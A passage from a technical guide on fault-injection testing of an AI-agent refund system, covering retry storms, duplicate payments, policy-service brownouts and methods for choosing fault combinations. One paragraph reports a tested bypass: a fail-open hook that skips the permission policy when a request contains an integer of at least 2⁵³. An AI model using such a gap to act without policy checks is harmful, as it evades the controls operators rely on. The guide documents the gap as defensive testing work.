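An agent may also hold a database connection while it waits for the model to respond. Suppose the orders database allows 100 connections at once. If each transaction takes 50 milliseconds, the database can complete 2,000 a second. If the agent waits two seconds for the model in the middle of each transaction, the limit falls to about 50 a second, although the database does hardly any more work per transaction.

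Replanning puts load on the model service too. In the refund example, a normal refund takes four model calls, so 100 refunds a second need 400 calls a second. If each retry after a timeout needs another model call, two retries per refund raise the total to 600. A retry storm at the payment service can therefore overload the model service, whose own clients may then start retrying. A slow model could also give the payment service some relief by delaying the agents' next attempts, until the model recovers and many delayed decisions arrive together.

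Charapko and colleagues study such interactions with MESSI, a simulator that records the state of every queue at each step and can replay a failure exactly. One simulated database had separate queues for short and long tasks, and each queue could take more processing slots when it fell behind. Each rule was reasonable alone, but extra slots for long tasks slowed the short ones, so the short-task queue took more slots too. Both queues kept adding slots until they reached their limits.

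There is less evidence about agents themselves. Charapko and colleagues propose a simulated agent with a "frustration" score that rises after every timeout or rejection. The agent waits and retries when the score is low, rewrites the query when it is moderate, and sends several queries in parallel when it is high. They plan to set the agent's parameters by observing real agents but have not yet done so.

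A retailer can measure its own agents more directly by making the payment service time out for a few hundred separate refunds and counting every payment request each agent makes, including reworded requests and those made through other tools. The load depends on the average number of attempts per refund. If 60% of agents stop after one attempt and 40% make five, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, and the vulnerable range starts at 150 ÷ 2.6, or about 58 refunds a second. The load generator that supplies the rest of the traffic should reproduce this mix.

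### SREGym's recipe

A tester can copy the retry storm in SREGym, the benchmark for repair agents. The storm combines a 50-millisecond timeout, up to 30 retries, 3,000 requests a second and a brief burst of processor load. Because each request can be attempted 31 times, an overload can in theory sustain itself when new requests alone would use just over 3% of capacity (1 ÷ 31). The timeout is so short that even a small delay can start the storm.

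The agents in this benchmark act as the engineers who diagnose and repair the failure, not as the clients whose retries cause the storm. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for such repairs, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with models available in March 2026.

Each of SREGym's metastable problems has two interacting causes, a bad application setting, such as the retry policy, and a limit on processing power or memory. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the system's configuration. The agents reliably found the bad setting, but none identified both causes in any run. In one run, Codex found the limit and then dismissed the bad setting as a side effect.

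In a related problem, a setting made programs clean up their memory far too often. One agent never looked at that setting. It saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services, concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction, and started trying to remove the rule, which did not exist.

Some agents nevertheless restored the service by correcting the bad setting and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the accumulated traffic. SREGym introduced 13 problems of new kinds, including metastable failures and disk faults. On these, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 28% of runs, Stratus with its better model in 18%, and Codex in 15%. The agents did so in 58% to 64% of runs on problems from older benchmarks. Newer models may well do better.

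A restart can make a system look healthy while one of the causes of the retry storm is still there. After any repair by a person or an agent, the tester should apply the same trigger again. If the storm comes back, the repair emptied the queues but left a cause in place.

### Testing the controls

To test protections against retry storms, the tester needs a clone of the payment system with accounts, a queue and a limit of 150 requests a second. After a baseline run at 100 refunds a second, the tester stops the clone for 30 seconds, restores it and leaves the traffic running. Recovery time runs from when the clone returns until 99% of refunds again finish within a minute and continue to do so for ten minutes. The tester also records the queue length and attempts per refund every second.

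One run covers only one combination of load and disturbance. Repeating it at 40, 60, 100 and 140 refunds a second, with stops of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds, shows which combinations the system can't recover from. Some runs should use a surge of customers instead of a stop, because *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found that either extra load or lost capacity can start a metastable failure. Google recommends trying both gradual and sudden increases in load, since caches may respond differently to them. If the system doesn't recover, the tester should lower the rate of new refunds in steps until it does. In a real incident, operators will need to know how low that rate must be, as AWS's engineers did when its lease manager got stuck in October 2025.

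The tester can then repeat the runs with one protection at a time.

**Backoff** means waiting longer after each failed attempt. Google recommends it for all automatic retries, and it eliminated the storm in Nyx. But if a client makes at most three attempts, backoff only delays the second and third, so the delays have to be long enough for the queue to drain. In the earlier example of a 30-second stop, even if no retries arrived until the backlog had cleared, refunds requested in the first 60 seconds would wait more than ten seconds, so 6,000 of them would need another attempt. The service can handle 50 extra requests a second, so it would need at least two minutes to absorb these retries. Delays of one, two and four seconds would be far too short.

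**Jitter** is a random amount of time added to each retry delay. Without it, requests that fail together are retried together. If 100 requests fail in the same second and are all retried ten seconds later, when 100 new requests also arrive, the service receives 200 requests in that second. The tester should compare the busiest seconds with and without jitter, because an average over a minute hides such peaks.

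**A retry budget** limits the total number of retries, however many requests fail. The retailer has spare capacity for 50 requests a second, so its budget must stay below that. Google gives the example of 60 retries a minute for each process, or one a second. With 40 agent processes, this limit keeps the load to at most 140 requests a second, but with 60 the load can reach 160, which is more than the service can handle. Testers should therefore repeat this test whenever the retailer adds processes. They should also check what the budget counts. If the payment library keeps the count, it may count a model's second call to the refund tool as a new request instead of a retry. Counting attempts by order would catch this.

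**A circuit breaker** stops all calls to a failing service for a set time, then lets a few through to test whether it has recovered. If breakers open when the payment service has 6,000 requests queued, the service clears them in 40 seconds, so a 60-second pause is long enough. But another 6,000 customers ask for refunds during that minute. If the agents save these requests and send them all at once when the breaker closes, the queue returns to 6,000. The agents should release saved requests gradually, and the test must continue well after the breaker closes. Agents may also react to the breaker's error message by trying another tool, so the tester should check for extra load on other tools.

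If each request carries its deadline, the payment service can also discard any request whose sender has stopped waiting, before it moves any money. It can then make up to 150 useful payments a second while 100 new refunds arrive, so the backlog shrinks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests reserving some capacity for recovery work so that new requests and retries don't compete for all of it.

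Protections that work separately can interfere with one another. In a MESSI simulation of a sudden surge, the database's scheduler would have coped after a short adjustment, but a second protection, which rejects requests at the entrance, reacted first and turned away short and long tasks alike. This prevented the scheduler from adjusting, so until the surge ended, the database completed fewer short tasks than it would have with the scheduler alone. After testing each protection separately, the tester should run all the protections the retailer intends to use together. The same tests apply to retries against the policy service.

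### Retries that repeat a payment

During the storm, the payment service also pays refunds whose senders have stopped waiting for a reply. If an agent gives each of its three attempts a new reference number, the customer with the broken coffee machine receives $540. The remedy is to make the payment idempotent, so that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Usually the client gives each action one identifier and reuses it on every retry, and the service checks the identifier before acting.

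Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this protection in November 2026 with a program that carries out agents' tool calls. The full version keeps a lasting record of every action, uses identifiers that the receiving system checks, and queries that system after a crash to find out whether the action took place, a step called reconciliation. Three simpler versions have no protection against repeats. Xu gave every version the same 96 model responses, recorded beforehand from 24 invented cases. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. On each platform, 4,000 trials were fault-free controls, and the rest tested ten types of fault and recovery from them. The receiving system kept its own count of actions, so the results did not depend on the program's own record.

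When the program crashed after an action or received the same request twice, each simpler version repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version never did. In later trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version again never did. The 34 trials in which the simpler versions did not repeat the action all involved changing the status of a case, where the receiving system checked the current status and refused the second change. Some of the repeats would have been harmless, such as writing the same value to a ticket twice, but a repeated refund would pay the customer twice.

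When only reconciliation was switched off, the program repeated no actions, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. At the retailer, the customer would not be paid twice, but the agent could not determine whether the money had been sent.

These protections reduced throughput. On Linux, the full version completed 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for the simplest. It also did not mark an action as finished without stored evidence, so faults in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A retailer that adds such protections should measure its capacity again, since lower capacity also lowers the load at which a storm can start. Reconciliation queries the service that is already overloaded, so the retry budget should include those queries.

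Xu's trials ran on a single machine, without overload and with recorded model responses, so they don't show whether a live agent would keep the same identifier when it rewords a request. It is safer for the agent loop to assign the identifier when the policy service approves a refund and attach it to every later attempt. A tester can check this by repeating the 30-second stop and confirming that each customer received the right sum once. Some test customers should have two broken machines on one order, because an identifier based only on the order number would block their second, legitimate refund.

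## Creating and measuring policy brownouts

The policy service decides whether a refund may go ahead, so a fault there can wrongly approve or refuse a refund as well as delay it. In a policy brownout, the service still runs but is slow, answers only some requests, applies out-of-date rules, or gives different answers depending on which copy handles the request. The phrase is not an established technical term.

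Cloud engineers already use "brownout" to mean temporarily switching off an application's optional components to cope with an overload or save energy, as in *Energy Efficient Scheduling of Cloud Application Components with Brownout* (Xu, Dastjerdi and Buyya, 2016). *Energy Efficient Scheduling of Application Components via Brownout* (2017) gives the example of a recommendation engine, which customers can do without for a while. Permission checks differ from these components because they are supposed to be mandatory.

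A complete outage of the policy service is easier to reason about than a brownout. No request gets a decision, so every outcome depends on whether the system fails open (allows the action) or fails closed (refuses it). In a brownout, that setting applies only to requests that get no decision in time, and it has no effect on wrong decisions that arrive promptly.

### How each form affects a refund

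Suppose the retailer's new rule is in force, so a reviewer's approval covers only one payment. Two requests arrive during a brownout. One is for a $60 refund on a broken kettle, which the rules allow without a review. The other repeats the $180 coffee-machine refund, because the payment service paid it but the agent never got the confirmation. The repeat has a new reference number, so the payment service would pay it again. The policy service should require another review for the repeat.

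In the column headed "Reuses a cached approval", the agent loop keeps each approval for five minutes and reuses it if the policy service doesn't respond in time.

| Brownout | Fails open | Fails closed | Reuses a cached approval | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decisions | Pays both, so one customer gets $360 | Pays neither | Pays the $180 again, has nothing cached for the kettle | Forbidden payment or blocked work |
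| Decisions for some requests only | As above for requests without a decision | As above for requests without a decision | As above for requests without a decision | Either of these, plus inconsistent treatment |
| Stale rules in every copy | Pays both | Pays both | Pays both | Forbidden payment |
| Copies that disagree | Pays the kettle, and the $180 if an outdated copy answers | The same | The same | Inconsistent treatment and some forbidden payments |

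A short delay in reaching its database can stop a policy service from answering most requests. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a policy service that Shaw built for agents. It writes every decision to a database before answering. Shaw sent it 30 requests a second and, for 20 seconds, delayed its database traffic by 50 milliseconds in each direction. Only about 12% of the requests sent during the delay received a decision. The service locks an organisation's log while it makes four round trips to the database, so an extra 100 milliseconds per trip adds 0.4 seconds to each decision. That alone limits the service to 2.5 decisions a second, and Shaw measured only about one.

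Other decisions arrive too late to use. Across 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and a fault-free control, 3.6% of Oathpost's decisions came after the client's two-second limit. At the retailer, a late decision could use up an approval without paying anyone. The policy service allows the payment and marks the approval as used after the agent has already timed out and refused the refund, so the agent needs another review when it tries again. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request so that the service can refuse once the deadline has passed, but has not tested this.

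A policy service might return **decisions for some requests only** because one of its three copies is down. If each request goes to a random copy, a system that fails closed blocks a third of legitimate refunds on the first attempt. With three attempts, an agent is blocked every time in only 4% of cases (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3), so retries nearly hide the fault. If the system fails open, retries make the fault worse. An agent that keeps resubmitting an unreviewed $180 refund has a 70% chance of reaching the dead copy within three attempts (1 − (2/3)³), and the agent loop then pays the refund.

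A service can also answer every request but skip some of its rules. When Shaw shut down the store that counts agents' earlier calls, Oathpost refused most requests from agents set to enforce the rules and fail closed. It kept processing requests from the other agents, treating their counts as zero and recording the affected rules as not evaluated. A limit of three refunds a day would stop working in the same way, with no error message.

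**Stale rules** often come from caches. Kubernetes (2024), a system for running software across many machines, can get permission decisions from an outside service. By default, it caches approvals for five minutes and refusals for 30 seconds, so an outdated approval can last ten times as long as an outdated refusal. Stale rules can also block legitimate work. If the retailer raised its limit for unreviewed refunds from $100 to $200, a system using an outdated copy would still require review of a $180 refund.

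*Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer for agents that allows a decision to be reused only for the same action, policy and state. Under that condition, the first $180 payment would invalidate the cached approval because it changes the state of the order. However, a policy copy that has not received the new rule cannot detect that it is out of date.

**Inconsistent copies** can make a system fail and recover repeatedly. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes such a case at a company that carries and protects web traffic. A database query produced a new configuration file for the company's bot detector every five minutes, and the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. Because the network kept recovering, engineers at first suspected an attack.

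The bad file also affected two versions of Cloudflare's software differently. The newer version returned errors, while the older one gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many legitimate visitors too. A fail-open or fail-closed setting could respond to the errors but not to the false scores, because they looked like ordinary scores. A tester can imitate both problems by switching one policy copy between old and new rules every few minutes, then repeating the test with a malformed rule.

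### Choosing whether to fail open or closed

Several agent tools fail closed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks coding agents' prompts for confidential data and blocks a prompt if the check takes more than ten seconds. Its reasoning is that exposing data is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Oathpost, however, fails open by default, even for agents meant to enforce the rules, and Shaw advises operators to change this.

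The retailer can compare the expected costs of failing open and failing closed. Let q be the share of requests that the rules would refuse, F the cost of a forbidden refund and B the cost of blocking a legitimate one. For each request without a decision, failing open costs qF on average and failing closed costs (1 − q)B. If q is 5% and a blocked refund costs $5 in staff time, failing closed costs $4.75. Failing open costs $9 for a $180 refund and $1 for a $20 refund. The costs are equal for a $95 refund, so the retailer could reasonably fail open below that amount and closed above it.

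This calculation no longer holds if people learn that the check is off, because q will then rise. A customer could ask for many $90 refunds during one brownout. A limit on the total that agents can pay without a decision would contain the loss.

Cloudflare used both approaches in an earlier outage. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that a data store many of the company's services relied on failed because of an outage at another cloud provider. Access, which controls logins to companies' applications, failed closed and refused every login that depended on a user's identity. For Turnstile, which checks that a website's visitors are human, engineers switched off a failing check so that visitors could get through. While it was off, someone could reuse a valid token. The equivalent at the retailer is using one approval for several refunds.

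The emergency override for Cloudflare's WARP client, a program on users' devices, failed too, because it depended on the same data store. A tester should therefore check that the retailer's staff can still approve refunds by hand during a brownout.

Cloudflare now falls back to the last known good configuration where possible, and otherwise decides case by case whether to fail open or closed. Falling back to old rules works well when a faulty rule change caused the brownout, but it reopens any loophole that the latest change closed.

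If the permission check is a language model, it and the agents may fail from a shared cause. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check reviews each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this mode as the default for new sessions on several plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code blocks an action when the check cannot evaluate it, for instance because the checking model is temporarily unavailable. If one provider runs both the agents' model and the checking model, an overload there can slow the agents and their permission check at the same time.

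### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google's outage on the same day began when a policy record with blank fields crashed Service Control, the policy checker for its cloud services. According to the incident report reproduced by Ventrata, Google released the new code region by region from 29 May, but this did not expose the fault because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. Google did not stage the rollout of the policy record.

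Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty part everywhere after about 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, the restarting Service Control tasks had no randomised backoff, so they all accessed the same database table at once and overloaded it. Google had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in its us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

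To outside observers, this looked like a brownout. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that identical requests to the fitness service Fitbit succeeded from some regions, while others got errors or no answer. Requests to Spotify consistently returned an "unauthorised" code. ThousandEyes concludes that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a lack of permission. This is an inference from outside measurements, and Google's report mentions only crashes. If the inference is correct, some requests received a wrong decision, which failing open would not have prevented.

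Two different sandbox tests would have exposed the two halves of this outage:

- **The crash.** Load the new code and give it policy records that use the new feature. Make each field in turn blank, missing, too long or of the wrong type. A record with 20 fields needs only 80 such tests, and one with the right field left blank would have crashed the checker. The staged rollout could not find this because it combined new code with old data.
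- **The overloaded database.** Run the real database software at the size of the largest region, restart every policy task at once under normal traffic, and measure the load on the shared table. Then repeat the test with random delays between restarts. A small replica might have passed, since Google reported this overload only in larger regions.

The tester should also run the two in sequence, because repairing the crash is what caused the mass restart.

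Google plans to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that a failed check no longer stops requests. When a quota check fails open, some use may exceed the quota. The retailer could let its limit on how often agents look up orders fail open too, while its limit on large refunds fails closed.

### One policy at four interception points

An agent system may check the same policy in several places, which creates another way for decisions to disagree. In November 2026, Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, compared four places where Oathpost can intercept an agent's action:

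- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code
- a gateway in front of a server that provides tools
- a proxy on the agent's network connection
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

All four query the same policy service, so their results can differ only because of how they translate the request or act on the response. Shaw used the wrapper as the baseline and sent the same test requests through the other three. In 1,865 comparisons, the decisions and the reasons for them were identical.

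The hook failed on five further requests, each containing an integer of at least 2⁵³. It could not convert the integer, so it treated the request as too large and never queried the policy service. When set to fail closed, the hook blocked the action but recorded no decision. It returned no verdict when set to fail open, so only the coding agent's own permission settings applied to the action. In that mode, an agent could avoid the policy by adding one very large number to a request, even without an outage.

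To measure how well the tests detect faults, Shaw also injected ten types of fault into the gateway, the proxy and the hook in 30 runs. The faults included carrying out a refused action, reversing a decision and dropping a request's arguments. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of request and fault in which the fault could have made a difference, and flagged nothing in a control run without faults.

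Comparing decisions alone found only 120 of the 217 cases with dropped arguments and 46 of the 131 with a dropped destination. The tests found the others by comparing what the policy service received with what the agent had sent. Suppose the retailer's gateway loses the amount of each refund. The policy service allows a $60 refund with or without the amount, so the decision looks right. The fault does harm only when a $180 refund gets through without a review. Even then, it is hard to find because a wrongly allowed action leaves an ordinary-looking trace.

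The perfect detection rate applies only to faults that the test suite was built to catch. When Shaw made 149 small changes to the code at the interception points, the tests missed 73, although some of those changes had no effect on behaviour. The comparisons also covered only part of the policy. The hook could not carry 77% of the usable test requests, mostly because of how the suite was set up. Shaw built both the system and the tests. None of the injected faults slowed the policy service.

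### A joint test for the refund system

Published tests rarely combine a policy fault with another fault. Microsoft's tutorial *Chaos Testing Your AI Agents with Agent SRE* makes tools slow or unreliable and adds a conflicting rule, but the policy check always responds. The tutorial also suggests combining delays with errors. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw injected faults into the policy service one at a time.

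The retailer's test should slow the policy service while the payment service returns errors. For a first calculation, suppose that:

- 1,000 customers request a $180 refund that a reviewer has already approved.
- The policy service takes between zero and eight seconds to answer, with every delay equally likely.
- The payment service reports an error for 10% of the refunds it pays, and the agent then requests the refund once more with a new reference number.
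- A refund counts as blocked if the agent refuses it at the first attempt.

The timeout is how long the agent loop waits for a decision. Kubernetes' *KEP-3221* uses three seconds in its examples, and PolicyGuard waits ten seconds. The table gives the expected results per 1,000 customers.

| Timeout | Decisions missed | Fails closed, no cache | Fails closed, reuses cached approvals | Fails open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
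| 1 second | 87.5% | 875 blocked, no duplicates | 875 blocked, 11 duplicates | None blocked, 88 duplicates |
| 3 seconds | 62.5% | 625 blocked, no duplicates | 625 blocked, 23 duplicates | None blocked, 63 duplicates |
| 10 seconds | 0% | None blocked, no duplicates | None blocked, no duplicates | None blocked, no duplicates |

Neither fault causes duplicates on its own. If only the policy service is slow, agents get their confirmations and have no reason to repeat the request. If only the payment service returns errors, the policy service responds to the second request in time and requests another review.

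The system that fails closed and reuses approvals makes a duplicate payment only if it gets the first decision in time and misses the second. If m is the share of decisions missed, the expected number of duplicates is 1,000 × (1 − m) × 0.1 × m. This is zero when the service is healthy or completely down, and peaks at 25 when the system misses half of the decisions. Testing only a complete outage would therefore reveal no duplicate payments.

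The table's calculation ignores load, which is the only reason a ten-second timeout looks ideal. Oathpost has 32 threads per process, so if each decision occupies a thread for four seconds, one process completes eight decisions a second. The retailer needs at least 100, so most requests would get no decision, whatever the timeout. The tester should therefore slow the policy service's database, as Shaw did. A network delay between the agents and the service would leave the service's threads free and hide this effect.

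Useful cache lifetimes to try are zero, 30 seconds and five minutes. The last two should give the same result for an agent that retries within seconds, but they differ when a customer writes again two minutes later, so the test needs some customers who do that. If the agent loop checks its cache before asking the policy service, as Kubernetes does, payment errors alone can cause duplicates.

Three timeouts, three cache lifetimes and two fail modes make 18 settings. The tester should run each setting four times: with no fault, with each of the two faults alone, and with both together. Allowing ten minutes for faults and ten for recovery in each run, the 72 runs take 24 hours. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends writing down the acceptable degradation and recovery time for each scenario. The retailer should do this before the first run.

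The tester then counts four results:

- **Forbidden refunds** are payments that the current rules would not have allowed. To measure them, the test should include requests for $180 with no review. With a three-second timeout, a system that fails open would pay about 63 in every 100.
- **Wrongly blocked refunds** are legitimate requests that the system refuses or has not paid by the end of the run. The tester should count refunds that arrive late separately.
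- **Duplicates** are second payments for the same item. They are forbidden as well, so the report should show the overlap instead of adding the two counts together.
- **Recovery time** runs from the end of the faults until refunds meet the same standard as in the retry-storm tests. The tester should also record when the last forbidden refund occurs, since cached approvals can outlive the faults.

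The counts should come from the payment service's accounts, not the policy service's log. Oathpost's log contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer. In a separate test, the log also contained decisions for 65 calls that the client had already let through and recorded as unchecked.

At the end of some runs, every policy copy should be restarted at once. Oathpost typically recovered within a second after a fault ended, but Shaw ran a single process at 30 requests a second, which is too small a test to produce the kind of overload that delayed Google's recovery.

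## Choosing fault combinations and estimating failure rates

The joint policy test needs only 72 runs because the tester already knows which two faults to combine. Without that knowledge, the tester has far more combinations to try. AgentCheck, Mazumder and Lia's tool, has twelve fault types in three families: tool execution, data quality and security. Suppose the retailer can inject twelve types at each of five points: the model service, the orders database, the payment service, the policy service and the messages to the reviewing agent. The retailer then has 12 × 5 = 60 single faults, 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs and 60 × 59 × 58 ÷ 6 = 34,220 triples to test.

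Agents vary from run to run, so each pair of faults needs repeated runs. Sixty faults form 1,770 pairs, and running each pair 30 times takes 53,100 runs. At 20 minutes each, as in the policy test, these would occupy one sandbox for two years, or ten years if each pair were tested with five different gaps between the faults. Sixty is also a modest number of faults. SREGym (Clark et al.) reports 3,623 workable combinations of one fault and one component across five applications, which make at least 1.3 million pairs even if both faults must be in the same application.

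### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three or more factors. The list is short because each test sets every factor, so it covers many pairs at once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two factors that have three values each and two that have two each. A constraint leaves 34 of the 36 possible tests, and nine of those cover every permitted pair. Nine tests would also cover every pair for the 18 settings in the retailer's policy test.

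The case for testing only small combinations comes from studies that NIST, the US standards institute, ran from 1999 to 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, three or more caused progressively fewer, and nearly all failures involved six or fewer. An older summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

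These studies counted parameter values, such as an altitude of zero together with a volume below 2.2. Faults in redundant systems can follow a different pattern, because engineers add spare copies so that one or two faults do no harm. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into four public test applications. In the three that ran four copies of each service, no combination of two or three faults made the chosen request fail, but some combinations of four did. For one request, raising the limit from two faults to four increased the number of injections from 68 to 1,360. Raising it to six took 18,919 injections and found nothing new. FastFI therefore starts with single faults and tries larger combinations only after exhausting the smaller ones. The retailer's policy service has three copies, so a search limited to pairs of faults would never disable all three.

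Covering arrays also work less well for faults than for settings. Suppose the tester treats each of five injection points as a factor with 13 values, one for each of 12 fault types and one for no fault. Of the 13⁵ = 371,293 possible tests, 169 are enough to cover every pair of values at any two points. But in a standard construction of this array, one test has no faults, 60 have four and 108 have five, so none has exactly two. If the model service returns an error at the first step, the agent may never reach the payment service. The test then doesn't exercise the payment fault, even though that fault counts as covered.

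The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out in a study of models that answer questions about images. If each of the 60 faults were a separate on-off factor, ten tests would cover every pair, but a typical test would inject about 30 faults at once. It is better to choose the faults by another method and use a covering array to vary the settings around them.

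### Working backwards from a correct outcome

In lineage-driven fault injection, the tester starts from a run that went well and works out what it depended on. Suppose every legitimate refund should get a decision. The policy service (P) can provide one, and if it doesn't, a member of staff can approve the refund through a manual console (M). Both routes need the same login service (L). If each letter means that the component has failed, a refund gets no decision when:

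(P or L) and (M or L)

The smallest sets of faults that satisfy this formula are L alone, and P together with M. The tester injects each set to see whether it stops refund decisions, and skips P alone because the console would still work. If a refund still gets a decision with L down, the trace will show another route, perhaps a stored login, which the tester adds to the formula to narrow the search.

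Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, 2016) applied this method to the request that starts the Netflix app and loads its first list of videos. The request had hundreds of potential failure points, and trying every combination would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The method covered the possibilities in just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures, several of which were triggered only by a combination of faults.

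To filter out false alarms, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues counted a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. A double refund that happens in 30% of runs would not have qualified. Their version also searched for ways to prevent a good result, so it could miss failures where an agent does something twice. It is also limited by the quality of the traces it learns from.

*Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, a later paper by Peter Alvaro and Tymon, describes another weakness of the method, which assumes that a request that once succeeded under certain faults will always succeed under them. The outcome can also depend on timing and, with agents, on the model, which may use a fallback in one run and give up in the next. The tester should therefore repeat an experiment several times before ruling out that combination of faults.

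Alvaro and Tymon also conjecture that injecting only delays, at the boundaries between components, would address most bugs in fault handling. The retailer would then have five faults and ten pairs to test. Testing only delays is a sensible start but probably too narrow for agents. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, five agent configurations passed 92% of cases with tool-execution faults but only 48% of those with bad data.

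### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that an organisation wants to prevent. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Then they look for what could lead a controller to behave in these unsafe ways.

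One loss for the retailer is paying more than it owes, and one unsafe command that could cause this is "pay" for an item it has already refunded. The second payment goes through only if the agent loop has no record of the first and the policy service applies the old rule. The analysis therefore identifies the combination of the lost confirmation and the late rule without searching through 1,770 fault pairs.

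Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a talk by Yury Niño, applies STPA to a bank's conversational agent. One hazard is that a slow connection causes a timeout while the agent still tries to complete a transaction. The proposed test delays calls to the bank by five seconds under heavy traffic and records a failure if the user sees a timeout and the bank has not processed the transaction. A test with only this criterion would miss the case closer to the stated hazard, in which the user sees a timeout but the money has moved.

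STPA depends on the analysts' diagram and imagination, so it can miss dependencies that nobody has drawn. It also doesn't estimate how likely each cause is.

### Adaptive search

An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three goals for such methods: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues search for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a score. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied this method and a related one to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random testing had found none.

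To search for severe outcomes, the retailer can score each run by the amount overpaid or the length of the longest queue. A double refund is harder to find this way because it either happens or doesn't, so most runs would score zero and the search couldn't tell which came closest. The tester can add a score for near misses, such as the number of seconds between the arrival of the new rule and the agent's second request. If a run misses by one second, the search then tries more runs with similar timing.

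Such a search can get stuck on one kind of failure and miss others, and failures without near misses are hard to find this way. With agents, the search may also be guided by a result that happened by chance, so the tester should rerun the worst cases with the same faults.

The retailer could reasonably take its first fault pairs from hazard analysis and the backward method, vary the settings with a covering array, and use adaptive search for the timing. It should also reserve some runs, perhaps a fifth, for random pairs, because the other methods can all miss a coupling that is absent from the diagrams, traces or scores they rely on.

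### Testing whether two faults interact

Once a pair produces failures, the tester needs to know whether the combination matters or whether one fault would have been enough. That takes four sets of runs: with neither fault, with A alone, with B alone and with both. If F is the share of runs that fail in each set, the interaction is:

I = F(AB) − F(A) − F(B) + F(0)

Suppose 1% of runs fail without a fault, 4% with only the lost confirmation, 3% with only the late rule and 30% with both. The lost confirmation adds three percentage points to the baseline and the late rule adds two, so if their effects added up, 6% of runs would fail with both. The interaction is the remaining 24 points (30 − 4 − 3 + 1).

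Whether the two faults interact can depend on the scale. On a multiplicative scale, the lost confirmation makes failure four times as likely and the late rule three times, so without an interaction, 12% of runs with both faults would fail. The observed 30% is well above that too. But if exactly 12% had failed, the interaction would have been six percentage points on the additive scale and zero on the multiplicative one.

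When faults are severe, the additive formula can show an interaction where none exists. Suppose two independent faults each make 60% of runs fail on their own, and no runs fail without them. With both faults, 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of runs will fail, and the formula gives 84 − 60 − 60 = −36 points. For faults this severe, it is better to compare the observed failure rate with the 84% that independence predicts. When failures are uncommon, the additive scale is usually more useful because it measures how many more customers are harmed. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

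The interaction combines four uncertain rates, so its uncertainty is large. With 30 runs in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point interaction is roughly 5 to 43 points. With 200 runs in each, it narrows to about 17 to 31. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Even if none of the 1,770 pairs interacted, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 88 of them. The tester should therefore confirm each flagged pair with new runs.

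Thirty runs of one customer's message provide less evidence than runs of 30 different messages, because the same wording may cause the same mistake each time. *When Messages Go Wrong* ran 100 tasks three times in each condition and calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs.

### From a sandbox rate to an operating rate

In the sandbox, both faults are present because the tester put them there. The result is a conditional rate, the chance of failure given the combination. The operating rate also depends on how often the combination occurs:

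operating rate = share of hours with the combination × chance of failure in such an hour

Suppose each run simulates one hour with a slow payment service and stale policy decisions, and 40 of 200 runs end in at least one double refund, a conditional failure rate of 20%. In the earlier beta-factor calculation, both faults occurred together in 0.0051% of hours if 5% of faults had a shared cause. The failure rate in operation is then 0.000051 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure every 100,000 hours (a little over 11 years).

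The units have to match. If each run covered a single refund instead of an hour, 20% would be the chance per refund. An hour with 1,000 refunds under the same conditions would then produce about 200 double refunds.

Both factors are uncertain, the shared fraction much more so. The 95% confidence interval for 40 failures in 200 runs is about 15% to 26%, while the retailer's uneventful year of records is consistent with any shared fraction from zero to about a third. The table gives the average number of hours between failures.

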